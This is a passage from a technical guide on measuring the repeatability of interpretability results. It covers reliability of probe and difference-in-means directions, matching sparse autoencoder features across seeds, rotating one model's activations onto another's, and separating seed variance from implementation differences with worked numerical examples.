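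That agreement gives a quick estimate of reliability without any resampling. If the activation differences from separate pairs have similar lengths and a mean cosine of p with each other, the reliability of an average over n pairs is approximately

r = np / (1 + (n − 1)p)

With 100 pairs, even p = 0.031 gives r = 0.76, so individual differences can look almost unrelated and still average to a fairly repeatable direction.

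The bootstrap raises the same issue. It draws a sample of the original size from the existing data, with replacement, so some texts appear more than once and others not at all. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trains probes on 32 pairs of texts in 2,048 dimensions. It repeats each fit on 200 bootstrap samples and treats a direction as stable if the mean cosine between the bootstrap directions and the full-data direction exceeds 0.8.

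For a difference in means, each bootstrap vector contains the full-data vector, with squared length S + N, plus a new error of roughly N. The expected cosine is therefore

√((S + N) / (S + 2N)) = 1/√(2 − r)

Even pure noise, with r = 0, gives a cosine of 0.71. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to r = 0.44, so directions from two independent samples would agree rather poorly at that threshold. The values will differ for probes, but comparing with the full-data direction inflates their apparent stability too.

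### Why probes are less repeatable than differences in means

Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the two kinds of direction on the same data. They copied activations from a model's written reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and trained probes to predict which activations would lead to the right answer. They did this for 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. They trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time.

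Each probe had five versions, and the median cosine between a probe's two least similar versions was 0.82 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.84 in Qwen2.5-7B. The difference-in-means vectors from the same data reached 0.99 in both models.

The true gap is probably wider. Any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their questions, so f = 0.75. The overlap correction lowers 0.82 and 0.84 to 0.28 and 0.36, but 0.99 only to 0.96. These values are rough because the correction treats a probe as an average, and they are probably too low for a typical pair because they start from the least similar pair.

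The probe weights and the difference-in-means vectors also pointed in different directions. Mehrafarin and Konstas multiplied each probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations and got almost exactly the difference-in-means vector (median cosine 0.99). But the median cosine between this product and the original weights was only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen.

A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the first entry of each activation is signal plus noise, and the second is only that noise. The two classes differ only in the first entry, so the difference in means points along (1, 0). The best probe subtracts the second entry to cancel the noise, so its weights are (1, −1), and its cosine with the difference in means is 0.71. In thousands of dimensions, a probe can cancel noise in many ways, and which ones it uses depends on the sample.

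The method used to find a direction can change the conclusion. In Eldagla and colleagues' Community Alignment data, the mean difference between preferred and rejected responses had a cosine of 0.45 with the pretrained reward head. The fitted population direction had a cosine of only 0.05 with that head, and it predicted people's choices better (70.5% against 63.8%).

Three settings determine where a probe ends up:

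- **Regularisation.** With equally sized classes and a very strong ridge penalty α, the weights are approximately the difference in means divided by 4α, so they point the same way as the difference in means. Weaker penalties leave more room for cancelling noise. Libraries such as scikit-learn set the penalty through C = 1/(αn), where n is the number of examples. Keeping C fixed while halving the data therefore doubles α, which can distort a split-half test.
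- **Feature scaling.** Many recipes divide each dimension by its standard deviation before fitting. To return to the original activation space, the code must divide each weight by the same number. If the fitted weights are (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 10, the correct direction is (1, 0.1). Forgetting this step gives a vector whose cosine with the correct one is 0.77.
- **Stopping rule.** If the weights start at zero and the classes are equal in size, the first step of gradient descent points along the difference in means, and later steps move away from it. Two people with the same data and penalty can therefore get different directions by stopping at different times. If the weights start at random values, early stopping adds a seed effect as well.

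### A procedure for measuring repeatability

Most of this work needs only one pass through the model. Eldagla and colleagues saved their activations once and ran 301 fits on them, which took about 15 hours of CPU time.

1. Save one activation vector per text, together with the user, question or speaker that it came from.
2. For a probe or another fitted direction, run five fitting seeds on the same data, then repeat them with several times as many iterations. If the cosines rise, the shorter fit was unfinished. A ridge-penalised probe should reach at least 0.999. Skip this step for a difference in means.
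3. Divide the data at random into disjoint halves, keeping everything from one user, question or speaker on the same side. Extract the direction from each half and compute the cosine, keeping α the same as in the full fit.
4. Repeat the division 20 times and calculate the standard deviation of the cosines. Dividing it by the square root of the number of divisions gives the uncertainty due to the choice of divisions. If the standard deviation is 0.02, 20 divisions bring this below 0.005. If it is 0.074, an uncertainty of 0.01 takes about 55. More divisions cannot make up for a small data set.
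5. Convert the mean split-half cosine to a full-sample reliability with the Spearman–Brown formula.
6. To get an error bar for the cosine between two directions, draw 200 bootstrap samples of whole users, questions or speakers. Recompute both directions and their cosine each time, and use the standard deviation. Ignore the bootstrap mean, because resampling adds noise that biases it.

The write-up should report the number of texts and independent units, along with the seed cosines, their range and their stopping rule. It should also report the mean split-half cosine, its standard deviation and the reliability calculated from that mean. If the samples in a test share data, it should state how much they overlap. If the direction serves as a classifier, it should report the correlation between the two halves' scores on held-out data alongside the ordinary cosine.

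## Comparing directions across separately trained models and dictionaries

A cosine between two directions is meaningful only if both vectors use the same coordinates. Two SAEs fitted with different seeds to the same activations from one model meet this condition. If a feature in one has a cosine of 0.95 with a feature in the other, both represent almost the same direction in the model.

Two language models trained from different seeds may not share coordinates, even if they have the same architecture and training data. Suppose every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream rotates its output by R, and every matrix that reads from the stream first undoes the rotation. Each residual-stream activation h becomes Rh, but the predictions stay the same. This holds exactly in models with RMSNorm once its learned scales are folded into the neighbouring weights. In LayerNorm models, the rotation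 must also leave the all-ones direction unchanged. The training loss depends only on predictions, so it does little to push two models toward the same coordinates. A concept could lie along (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in the other, and the cosine between those directions would be 0.

Many comparisons between models don't require aligning their activation spaces. Rotating a model's activation space preserves the angles between its vectors, so a replicator can compare the cosine between the evil and sycophancy vectors in one model with the same cosine in another. Alignment is needed to compare a vector from one model directly with a vector from the other.

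### Matching the features of two dictionaries

An SAE's features have no fixed order, so a replicator must find each feature's partner before comparing them. Suppose dictionary A contains a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.8, 0.6), and dictionary B contains b₁ = (0.96, 0.28) and b₂ = (0, 1). All four vectors have length 1, and their cosines are:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.96 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0.94 | 0.60 |

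Maximum-cosine matching from A to B takes the largest value in each row. That value is in b₁'s column for both of A's features, and at a threshold of 0.7 both have a match. Matching from B to A takes the largest value in each column, 0.96 and 0.60, so only one of B's two features has a match.

Hungarian matching gives every feature exactly one partner and maximises the total cosine. Pairing a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂ gives a total of 1.56, while the only alternative gives 0.94. The method therefore chooses the first pairing, in which one of the two pairs has a cosine above 0.7. Real dictionaries allow too many pairings to try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in time that grows with the cube of the dictionary size. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), matching two dictionaries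 of 65,536 features took a few hours on a multi-core processor.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses a third rule, which discards all pairs below the threshold and then finds the largest set of one-to-one matches among the rest. This never gives fewer matches than Hungarian matching with the same threshold, and can give more. Some papers use optimal transport instead. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* notes that this is equivalent to Hungarian matching when the dictionaries have equal width, every feature has equal weight and there is no regularisation.

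### How many features a second seed recovers

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained nine SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for all nine and varied only the starting weights.

An SAE has a decoder, whose vectors are the dictionary directions, and an encoder, which has one vector per feature for computing the coefficients. Paulo and Belrose ran Hungarian matching on the encoder and decoder separately. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Between two of the SAEs, 42% of features met this standard, and 30% did for SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. About 35% of the features in a Pythia SAE had no counterpart in any of the other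 eight.

A feature without a counterpart in the other SAE can still look meaningful. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automated test rated this description as accurate. Its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

An earlier write-up from Paulo and Belrose's research group, EleutherAI, reported 53% instead of 42% for the same layer, width and threshold. It is unclear why the figures differ, so a replicator who gets 50% has little reason to suspect an error in their own code.

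Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how often each feature reappears across SAEs that differ only in their starting weights. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of them, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

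These rates are more useful than an overall percentage to someone looking for one published feature. Failing to find a feature that reappears in 95% of runs suggests a real discrepancy, while failure is the expected result for one that reappears in 5%. A few extra seeds are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since a feature with a rate of 75% has a 24% chance of appearing in every one of five new SAEs.

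Song and colleagues' measure, PW-MCC, doesn't use a threshold. It is the mean absolute cosine similarity over all pairs matched by the Hungarian algorithm. It reached about 0.80 for SAEs with 16,384 features on the residual stream of Pythia-160M.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measures the share of features whose nearest neighbour has a cosine above 0.9. Over 15 pairs of SAEs, the share was 20% after training on 200 million activations.

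| Study | Features per SAE | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Hungarian, encoder and decoder both at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | Same | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | Maximum cosine at least 0.7 | 75% |
| Song and colleagues, Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Hungarian, mean cosine | 0.80 |
| *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* | Not compared here | Maximum cosine above 0.9 | 20% |

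### Why the percentages differ

The choice between Hungarian and maximum-cosine matching explains little of this spread. Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same share of matched features with either rule. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, 97.8% of the features that matched under at least one rule matched under both.

The threshold matters much more. Song and colleagues sorted 16,383 matched pairs from two SAEs by cosine, which makes it possible to apply several thresholds to the same two dictionaries:

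| Threshold | Pairs above it |
|---|---|
| 0.58 | 83% |
| 0.34 | 92% |
| 0.20 | 98% |

The lowest of these is barely above chance. A feature compared with F random directions in d dimensions has an expected maximum cosine of at most

√(2 ln F / d)

With 16,384 features in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions, this is 0.16. A headline of 98% at a threshold of 0.20 would therefore say very little.

Width also has a large effect on the share of features that match across seeds. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on a Google embedding model, which turns each text into a single vector, and then repeated three of them with another seed. The share of matching features fell from 91.8% with 512 features to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, but the number of matching features rose from about 470 to 3,560 and then 17,900.

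This helps explain why two groups interpret similar results in opposite ways. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs diverge as they grow. Peng and colleagues argue that larger SAEs recover more of a common set of features, starting with the most frequent. In their experiments, about 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature SAE had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072 features.

However, the 32,768-feature SAE was wider than the other two and also allowed more features to be active at a time (64 instead of 32). When Gerasimov and colleagues raised this limit from 32 to 64 at a fixed width, the share of features that reappeared in nearly every run fell from 62% to 52%.

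Longer training raises the match rate, but only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of features that almost never reappear levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Training on little data gives a much lower match rate. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* used many passes over just 12,288 activations, and under 0.4% of features matched between seeds.

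The studies disagree about which kind of SAE is most repeatable. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients, while a standard ReLU SAE sets negative coefficients to zero and uses a penalty to limit how many remain. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. In the latter study, 81% of ReLU features reappeared in nearly every run, compared with 52% of TopK features at similar sparsity. But the ReLU SAE reconstructed the activations less well, explaining 83% of their variance compared with 89% for TopK.

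Song and colleagues found the reverse, with TopK among the most consistent of seven types. Their standard SAEs had many rarely active features with low cosines, which pulled down the average. The team also tuned each type for the highest PW-MCC. Since the studies differ in model, tuning and training length, a replicator should measure seed variation for the exact recipe instead of relying on a general ranking.

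### When a feature disappears but its subspace remains

A new SAE can lack a matching feature and still capture the same information. Suppose one SAE describes a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another uses (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). No cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.71, but both sets span the same plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the directions were spread over the whole space and 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly under every seed, while features for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

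In GPT-2, the features that rarely reappeared occupied effective dimensions equal to about 59–65% of the space, compared with 80% for the stable features. The main axes of the rarely reappearing features in one SAE also described such features in another SAE well. This supports the explanation, but a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would also contain about 60% of an average vector's squared length, so any claim that a subspace has replicated needs to be compared with that baseline.

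Removing unstable features did less damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. They used this ratio to make the comparison fair, because the unstable features were active less than half as often.

Two features with a high cosine similarity can still have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether removing a feature has the same effect as removing its match in another SAE. At one layer of DINOv2, a vision model, 208 of 512 strong matches failed this test. If a published claim concerns what a feature does, a replicator should repeat the intervention as well as the cosine comparison.

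### Aligning two models with a rotation

When the vectors come from different models, orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the rotation that best maps one model's activations onto the other's. The result may also include a reflection. The method has four steps:

1. Run the same texts through both models and record activations at the same layer and token positions. Subtract each model's mean and stack the activations as the rows of matrices X₁ and X₂.
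2. Compute M = X₂ᵀX₁.
3. Factor M into UΣVᵀ with a singular value decomposition, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ only stretches or shrinks.
4. Drop Σ and set R = UVᵀ. Multiplying the second model's activations by R puts them in the first model's coordinates.

Suppose the first model represents four tokens as (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the second represents them as (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Then

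M = [0 −2; 8 0] and R = [0 −1; 1 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying (0, 2) by R gives (2, 0), and the other three activations also land on their partners. A concept along (1, 0) in the first model and (0, 1) in the second has a cosine of 0 before alignment and 1 after it.

The method can also produce agreement where none exists. In 512 dimensions, R has 130,816 adjustable parameters, and a few dozen unrelated activations of similar length are nearly at right angles to one another. Some rotation will therefore map them almost exactly onto another such set of the same size. A replicator should fit R on many more tokens than there are dimensions, leave out the texts used to extract the directions, and test the alignment on new texts. Repeating the fit with the texts paired at random gives the alignment expected by chance.

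### Nine copies of Pythia-70m

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, independent researcher Jordan McCann applied this method to nine copies of Pythia-70m trained with different seeds. McCann trained a separate SAE for each copy and compared their decoders without aligning them. At the intermediate layers, the mean maximum cosine was 0.91 to 0.93, and at least 99% of features had a match above 0.5.

One copy's SAE nevertheless failed when McCann applied it to another copy's activations. Explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the mean, was negative from the output of the third layer onwards. A single Procrustes rotation for each pair of models raised it to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations looked like random draws from all possible rotations.

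A decoder writes in the coordinates of the activations it reconstructs, so if the second model's activations are a rotated version of the first model's, its decoder directions should be rotated too. This conflicts with McCann's conclusion that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinates.

An SAE eight times as wide as Pythia-70m's 512-dimensional residual stream has 4,096 features. If one such dictionary is randomly rotated relative to another, each feature's expected maximum cosine with the other dictionary is at most √(2 ln 4,096 / 512) ≈ 0.18. This limit holds even if the features cluster together, because the rotation randomizes each feature's direction relative to the other dictionary. A mean maximum cosine of 0.91 is therefore incompatible with independently trained dictionaries in randomly rotated coordinates.

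One possible explanation is that all the SAEs began with the same random weights. Features that moved little during training would still resemble one another, whatever the models had learned. McCann used only 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or 65,536 activations per model, to train and evaluate the Pythia SAEs. With so little data, independent SAEs would probably match poorly even on a single model. A wide dictionary can also reconstruct activations fairly well with directions close to its random starting point.

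Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which probably inflated an earlier study's matches between layers. Shared starting weights can inflate matches even after long training. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, two SAEs with the same starting weights but different data orders still shared 30% of their features after 200 million activations, compared with 20% for SAEs with different starting weights.

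McCann does not report how the SAEs were initialised, so the high decoder cosines remain unexplained. Three checks would help:

- See whether feature 12 in one SAE usually matches feature 12 in the other. Independent SAEs have no reason to agree on the numbering.
- Compare each trained decoder with its starting weights.
- Retrain the SAEs with a different fitting seed for each model. If the cosines fall to about 0.18, shared initialisation was the cause.

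The evidence that the models use different coordinates does not depend on the decoder cosines, because the failed transfer and its recovery come from the activations. But high explained variance is a weak test of whether two models share features. In a much smaller model McCann also studied, an SAE explained 94–98% of the variance in random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Aligning the main axes of variation may therefore be enough to restore the reconstruction.

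A stricter test is whether the same SAE feature activates on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation between activity patterns was 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after, depending on the layer. The rotation recovers a good deal of common structure but leaves much unmatched. The rotations' random appearance doesn't add to this evidence, because fitting R to two unrelated sets of activations would also produce a random-looking rotation.

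McCann also added three difference-in-means vectors from one Pythia copy to the others without rotating them. The vectors changed the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. The paper calls this "inverted" transfer, but it measures the change with KL divergence, which captures only size, not direction. The result therefore shows that the vectors disrupted the other models, not that they pushed predictions the opposite way. In the accompanying post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann lists better steering after rotation as an untested prediction.

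### Checkpoints and fine-tuned copies

Coordinates can also drift while a single model trains. McCann compared Pythia-70m at step 3,000 with the final model at step 143,000. An SAE transferred between the two checkpoints had an explained variance of −0.86 before rotation and 0.73 after.

The size of the drift is easier to interpret as a cosine. If ‖R − I‖² is the sum of the squared entries of R minus the identity matrix, then averaging over all orientations gives

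average cosine before and after rotation = 1 − ‖R − I‖² / 2d

McCann reports ‖R − I‖ = 16.81 for the two checkpoints, which gives an average cosine of 1 − 282.6/1,024 = 0.72. Between different training seeds, the distance is 31.99 and the average cosine is almost exactly zero. The checkpoints are about half as far apart as the seeds, but a typical direction keeps most of its orientation from one checkpoint to the other.

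Coordinate drift matters for studies that follow a persona vector through training. In OLMo-3-7B, for example, early vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with the final one. Part of the gap between 0.3 and 1 could come from drifting coordinates rather than a change in how the model represents the trait. McCann's estimate comes from one layer and one pair of checkpoints, so we can't use it to determine how much drift contributes in OLMo. Fitting a rotation between the OLMo checkpoints on neutral texts, then recomputing the cosine, would separate drift from a change in representation.

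Copies of a base model fine-tuned under different seeds all start with the same weights and coordinates, unlike models trained from scratch under different seeds. The fine-tuning seeds change the order of the data and the starting values of any added weights. McCann cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which SAEs usually transferred between base and chat models, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning rotates the coordinates only slightly.

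Shared weights can also keep particular directions consistent across separately trained models. McCann trained five copies of a tiny model to track nested brackets, all with the same frozen input and output weights. A steering vector for nesting depth, which the shared output weights act on directly, worked about as well in the other copies as in the original. A vector for closing brackets, which depended more on the separately trained layers, did not transfer properly.

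To check whether two fine-tuned copies of a model still share coordinates, a replicator can run the same neutral texts through both, subtract each copy's mean activation and compute the cosine between the two activations of each token. If these cosines are close to 1, the raw cosine between the copies' trait vectors is meaningful. If they are low but rise on new texts after a Procrustes rotation, the replicator should report the trait cosine both before and after alignment.

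## Separating seed variance from implementation differences

Two programs can analyze the same model in the same coordinates and still report different cosines. Running each program once can't show why, because each result reflects both the code and the random draws. A replicator can separate these effects by running both programs on several sets of random draws, using the same sets for both.

### The crossed design

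In a crossed design, every implementation runs on every set of draws. The cosine that implementation i gives with draw set j on rerun k is

y_ijk = μ + A_i + S_j + (AS)_ij + ε_ijk

Here μ is the overall mean, and the implementation effect A_i is how far implementation i's average lies above or below μ. The seed effect S_j shifts every implementation's cosine by the same amount on draw set j. The interaction (AS)_ij is a further shift specific to implementation i on draw set j. The residual ε_ijk is the variation between reruns of the same program on the same draws, for example from rounding.

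Suppose two implementations each run on the same five draw sets:

| Draw set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation A | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.030 |
| Implementation B | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.030 |
| Difference | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.021 |

If the replicator treats the ten runs as unrelated, the standard error of the difference between the means is

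√(0.03²/5 + 0.03²/5) = 0.019

The gap of 0.08 is about four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 95% confidence interval, using a t distribution with eight degrees of freedom, runs from 0.036 to 0.124.

Matching the runs by draw set gives a more precise answer. Subtracting within each column cancels S_j, and the five differences have a standard error of 0.021/√5 = 0.0095, half the earlier value. In general, if both implementations have the same standard deviation and their results have a correlation of ρ across draw sets,

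paired standard error = unpaired standard error × √(1 − ρ)

In this example ρ is 0.75. The interval narrows to 0.054–0.106, even though pairing leaves only four degrees of freedom.

The same numbers can be used to split the run-to-run variance into its sources. Within each implementation, this variance is 0.03² = 0.0009. Interaction and residual together account for 0.000225 of it, which is half the variance of the differences. The other 0.000675, or 75%, is seed variance that both implementations share. Such estimates can be negative when a component is small. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), which splits the variation in a model's decisions about complaints, sets negative values to zero.

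With one run per cell, the interaction can't be separated from the residual. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) leaves interactions out of its model, and therefore warns against describing its residual as pure repeat noise. Rerunning a few cells on the saved draws measures the residual directly. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* repeated its computation on a second GPU, and its measure of the distance between SAEs, which was near 1, changed by at most 0.0003. If reruns in the example were that stable, nearly all of the 0.000225 would be interaction.

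Estimating seed noise without repeated runs is risky. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained small language models under 16 combinations of design choices. It first estimated the noise from the spread of the effects, assuming that most choices did nothing, and got a standard error of 0.0102 for each effect. Repeated runs then gave a standard deviation of 0.0036 for a single run, which implies a standard error of 0.0018 for an effect measured with one seed per combination. Several of the choices presumably had real effects, which the first method counted as noise.

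### Sharing the draws, not the seed number

Pairing only helps if the draws affect both programs in a similar way. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared tax policies with and without a basic income in an economic simulator, using 22 shared seeds. Paired outcomes had correlations of 0.68 to 0.99. For one training objective, the estimated effect on wealth inequality was −0.039, with a 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it. Pairing leaves the standard error unchanged when the correlation is zero and increases it when the correlation is negative. With five seeds and zero correlation, pairing widens the interval because the t multiplier rises from 2.31 to 2.78.

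Two programs given the same seed can draw different random numbers. With seed 0, the first random number between 0 and 1 is 0.844 in Python's built-in random module, 0.549 in NumPy's older interface and 0.496 in PyTorch on a CPU. Even within one library, an extra random call, such as shuffling the data before setting the initial weights, changes every later draw.

The first implementation should therefore save its random draws for the second to load: the identifiers of the selected prompts, the generated texts as token IDs, the initial weights of any probe or SAE, and the order of the training batches. If the second implementation can't load some of these, for instance because its SAE has a different shape, those draws remain unpaired.

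Seeds also need to be compared on the same evaluation data. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of models that train on their own answers, tested seed 0 on a full set of problems but seeds 1 and 2 on only 175 of them, so the difference between seeds could have come from the problems. Rescoring seed 0 on the same 175 needed no new runs. On those problems, a method that trains on majority-vote answers lost 0.55 problems for each one it gained with seed 0, compared with 1.53 and 1.33 with the other two seeds. The change from a net gain to a net loss therefore came from the seeds.

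A write-up should state which random draws changed between runs. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) studies how a student model picks up traits from a teacher's seemingly unrelated output. It specifies that its five seeds change the student's initial adapter weights and the data order, but not the teacher-generated data set.

### Why changing one factor at a time can fail

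An implementation effect usually combines several choices, and these can interact with each other as well as with the seed. Suppose the original study and the replication differ in both chat template and layer, and someone runs all four combinations:

| | Original layer | Replicator's layer |
|---|---|---|
| Original template | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Replicator's template | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Starting from the original setup, changing only the template lowers the cosine by 0.01 and changing only the layer lowers it by 0.02, which together explain just 0.03 of the 0.08 gap. Starting from the replicator's setup, restoring the original template raises the cosine by 0.06 and restoring the layer raises it by 0.07, a total of 0.13. Two people who each changed one factor at a time, but started from different setups, could therefore disagree about whether either choice matters. The difference comes from an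 interaction of −0.05 between template and layer, which can only be measured with the full table. With many choices the full table becomes too large, but a replicator can still cross the two or three most likely causes. *SafetyRepro* (2026), which examines model rankings on alignment benchmarks, includes interaction terms for pairs such as template and decoding method.

Interactions of this size occur in the persona-vector recipe itself. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied five prompt pairs to 100 questions for each of 20 concepts in three models. They scaled the resulting 500 activation differences per concept to length 1 and divided the variation in their direction by source. On average, the question accounted for 42%, the prompt pair for 16%, and the interaction between them (including any residual) for 42%.

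The small share for prompts is misleading, because there were only five of them. Dividing each share by its degrees of freedom (4 for prompts, 99 for questions, 396 for the interaction) and removing the interaction's contribution from the other two gives variance components of about 19% for prompts, 30% for questions and 51% for the interaction. Averaging then shrinks each component according to how many independent draws it includes. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, uses this step to plan how many seeds and maps to run. For the persona vectors, it gives

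19/5 + 30/100 + 51/500 = 3.8 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 4.2

The choice of prompts therefore causes about 90% of the sampling error in the averaged vector. This estimate is rough because the shares are averages over concepts, layers and models, but doubling the number of prompt pairs should nearly halve the error variance, while doubling the number of questions would barely change it. A split-half test that divides only the questions would miss most of this error.

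### Two implementations are not a sample of implementations

The worked example shows that programs A and B differ, but it gives little information about how much a third program would differ from either. The standard deviation of their two means is 0.08/√2 = 0.057, based on a single degree of freedom. If results were normally distributed across implementations, the 95% interval for their true standard deviation would run from about 0.025 to 1.8, although a cosine can't have a standard deviation above 1. With ten independent implementations, the interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. But many programs share code from the same library or published notebook, so they aren't independent.

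The same difficulty affects comparisons between types of SAE. In one common test, a language model describes a feature and another model scores how well the description predicts where the feature is active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compared how much these scores vary with the test procedure and with the SAE type. For one score on Pythia-160M, the random draw of example texts accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE type for less than 7%. Other scores also varied more with the procedure than with the SAE type. But the study included only three types, so it gives only a rough idea of how much scores vary across SAE types in general.

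Averages over a few seeds also differ by chance. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trained four SAE variants with three seeds each and divided the variance in their scores among variant, seed and training snapshot. For two common scores, the variant's share of the variance was 0.09 and 0.10. If the variants were identical and only the seeds mattered, the variance of the three-seed means would still be a third of the seed variance, and the variant share would be about (1/3)/(1/3 + 1) = 0.25. A share of 0.10 is therefore no evidence that the variants differ.

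### Forty-five cosines from ten runs

Ten runs of one procedure give 45 pairwise cosines, but these are not independent. Each run appears in nine of them, so one faulty run lowers all nine. If each cosine is a constant plus one independent contribution from each of its two runs, dividing the standard deviation of the cosines by √45 gives a standard error 3.3 times too small.

The jackknife corrects for this by leaving out one run at a time. With G runs, it recomputes the mean cosine G times, each time without one run, and combines the results:

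standard error = √( (G − 1)/G × Σ (θ₍₋g₎ − θ̄)² )

Here θ₍₋g₎ is the mean without run g, and θ̄ is the average of these G means. Suppose three of four runs agree with one another at 0.90, and the fourth has a cosine of 0.60 with each of them. The mean of the six cosines is 0.75. Leaving out the odd run gives 0.90, and leaving out any other run gives 0.70. The jackknife standard error is

√(3/4 × (0.15² + 3 × 0.05²)) = 0.15

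Treating the six cosines as independent would give 0.067. A bootstrap over runs needs care because drawing the same run twice creates a pair with a cosine of exactly 1.

In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026), Yang, Yu and colleagues used this leave-one-out approach on small models trained on an artificial language. They trained ten models to predict the next word and ten to judge grammar, changing only the starting weights within each group. They mapped where each model's activations matched brain scans of people learning the language. Among the prediction models, the 45 pairs of maps had a mean correlation of 0.868 (95% interval 0.793 to 0.943). In the same layer, the mean among the grammar models was 0.113 (0.003 to 0.224).

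Only four of the ten grammar models matched the brain data significantly, so the result of a single training run would have depended largely on its seed. Yet the geometry of the grammar models was slightly more repeatable than that of the prediction models, with mean correlations between runs of about 0.77 and 0.71 respectively. Stable geometry therefore does not guarantee that a conclusion based on it will repeat.

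Runs can also be dependent because they draw on the same pool of texts. *Beyond Differences* (2026) corrects for this with a formula by Nadeau and Bengio. For J seeds with sample variance s² and a correlation of ρ between seeds, the variance of the mean is

s² × (1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ))

With five seeds and ρ = 0.2, the variance is 0.45s² instead of 0.20s², so the standard error is 1.5 times as large. Adding more seeds cannot bring the variance below 0.25s². If the draw sets in the worked example overlapped this much, the paired standard error would rise from 0.0095 to 0.014, and the gap would still be more than five standard errors.

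### Comparing cosines near 1

The same drop in cosine widens the angle more when the cosine is close to 1. A drop from 0.62 to 0.60 widens the angle by 1.4 degrees, from 51.7 to 53.1, while a drop from 0.99 to 0.97 widens it by 6 degrees, from 8.1 to 14.1. If these are cosines between repeated estimates of one direction, the ratio of noise to signal is 1/r − 1, where r is the cosine, and it triples from 0.010 to 0.031 when the cosine drops from 0.99 to 0.97.

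Ordinary error bars also fail for cosines near the limit of 1. With a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.02, an error bar of two standard deviations extends to 1.02. It is better to convert each cosine r to an angle, or to Fisher's transformed value ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), before averaging and comparing. The conversion makes little difference in the worked example because all the values lie between 0.51 and 0.65.

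### Resampling texts does not measure training variation

A bootstrap over prompts shows how much a result would change with other prompts on the same trained models, so it can't show how much the result would change with a new training run. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) averages over three seeds and then resamples problems to compute its intervals. It states that its intervals have this limit and reports each seed's result separately.

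Both sources of error can go into one standard error. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors with three training seeds, uses

SE² = V_boot + s²/3

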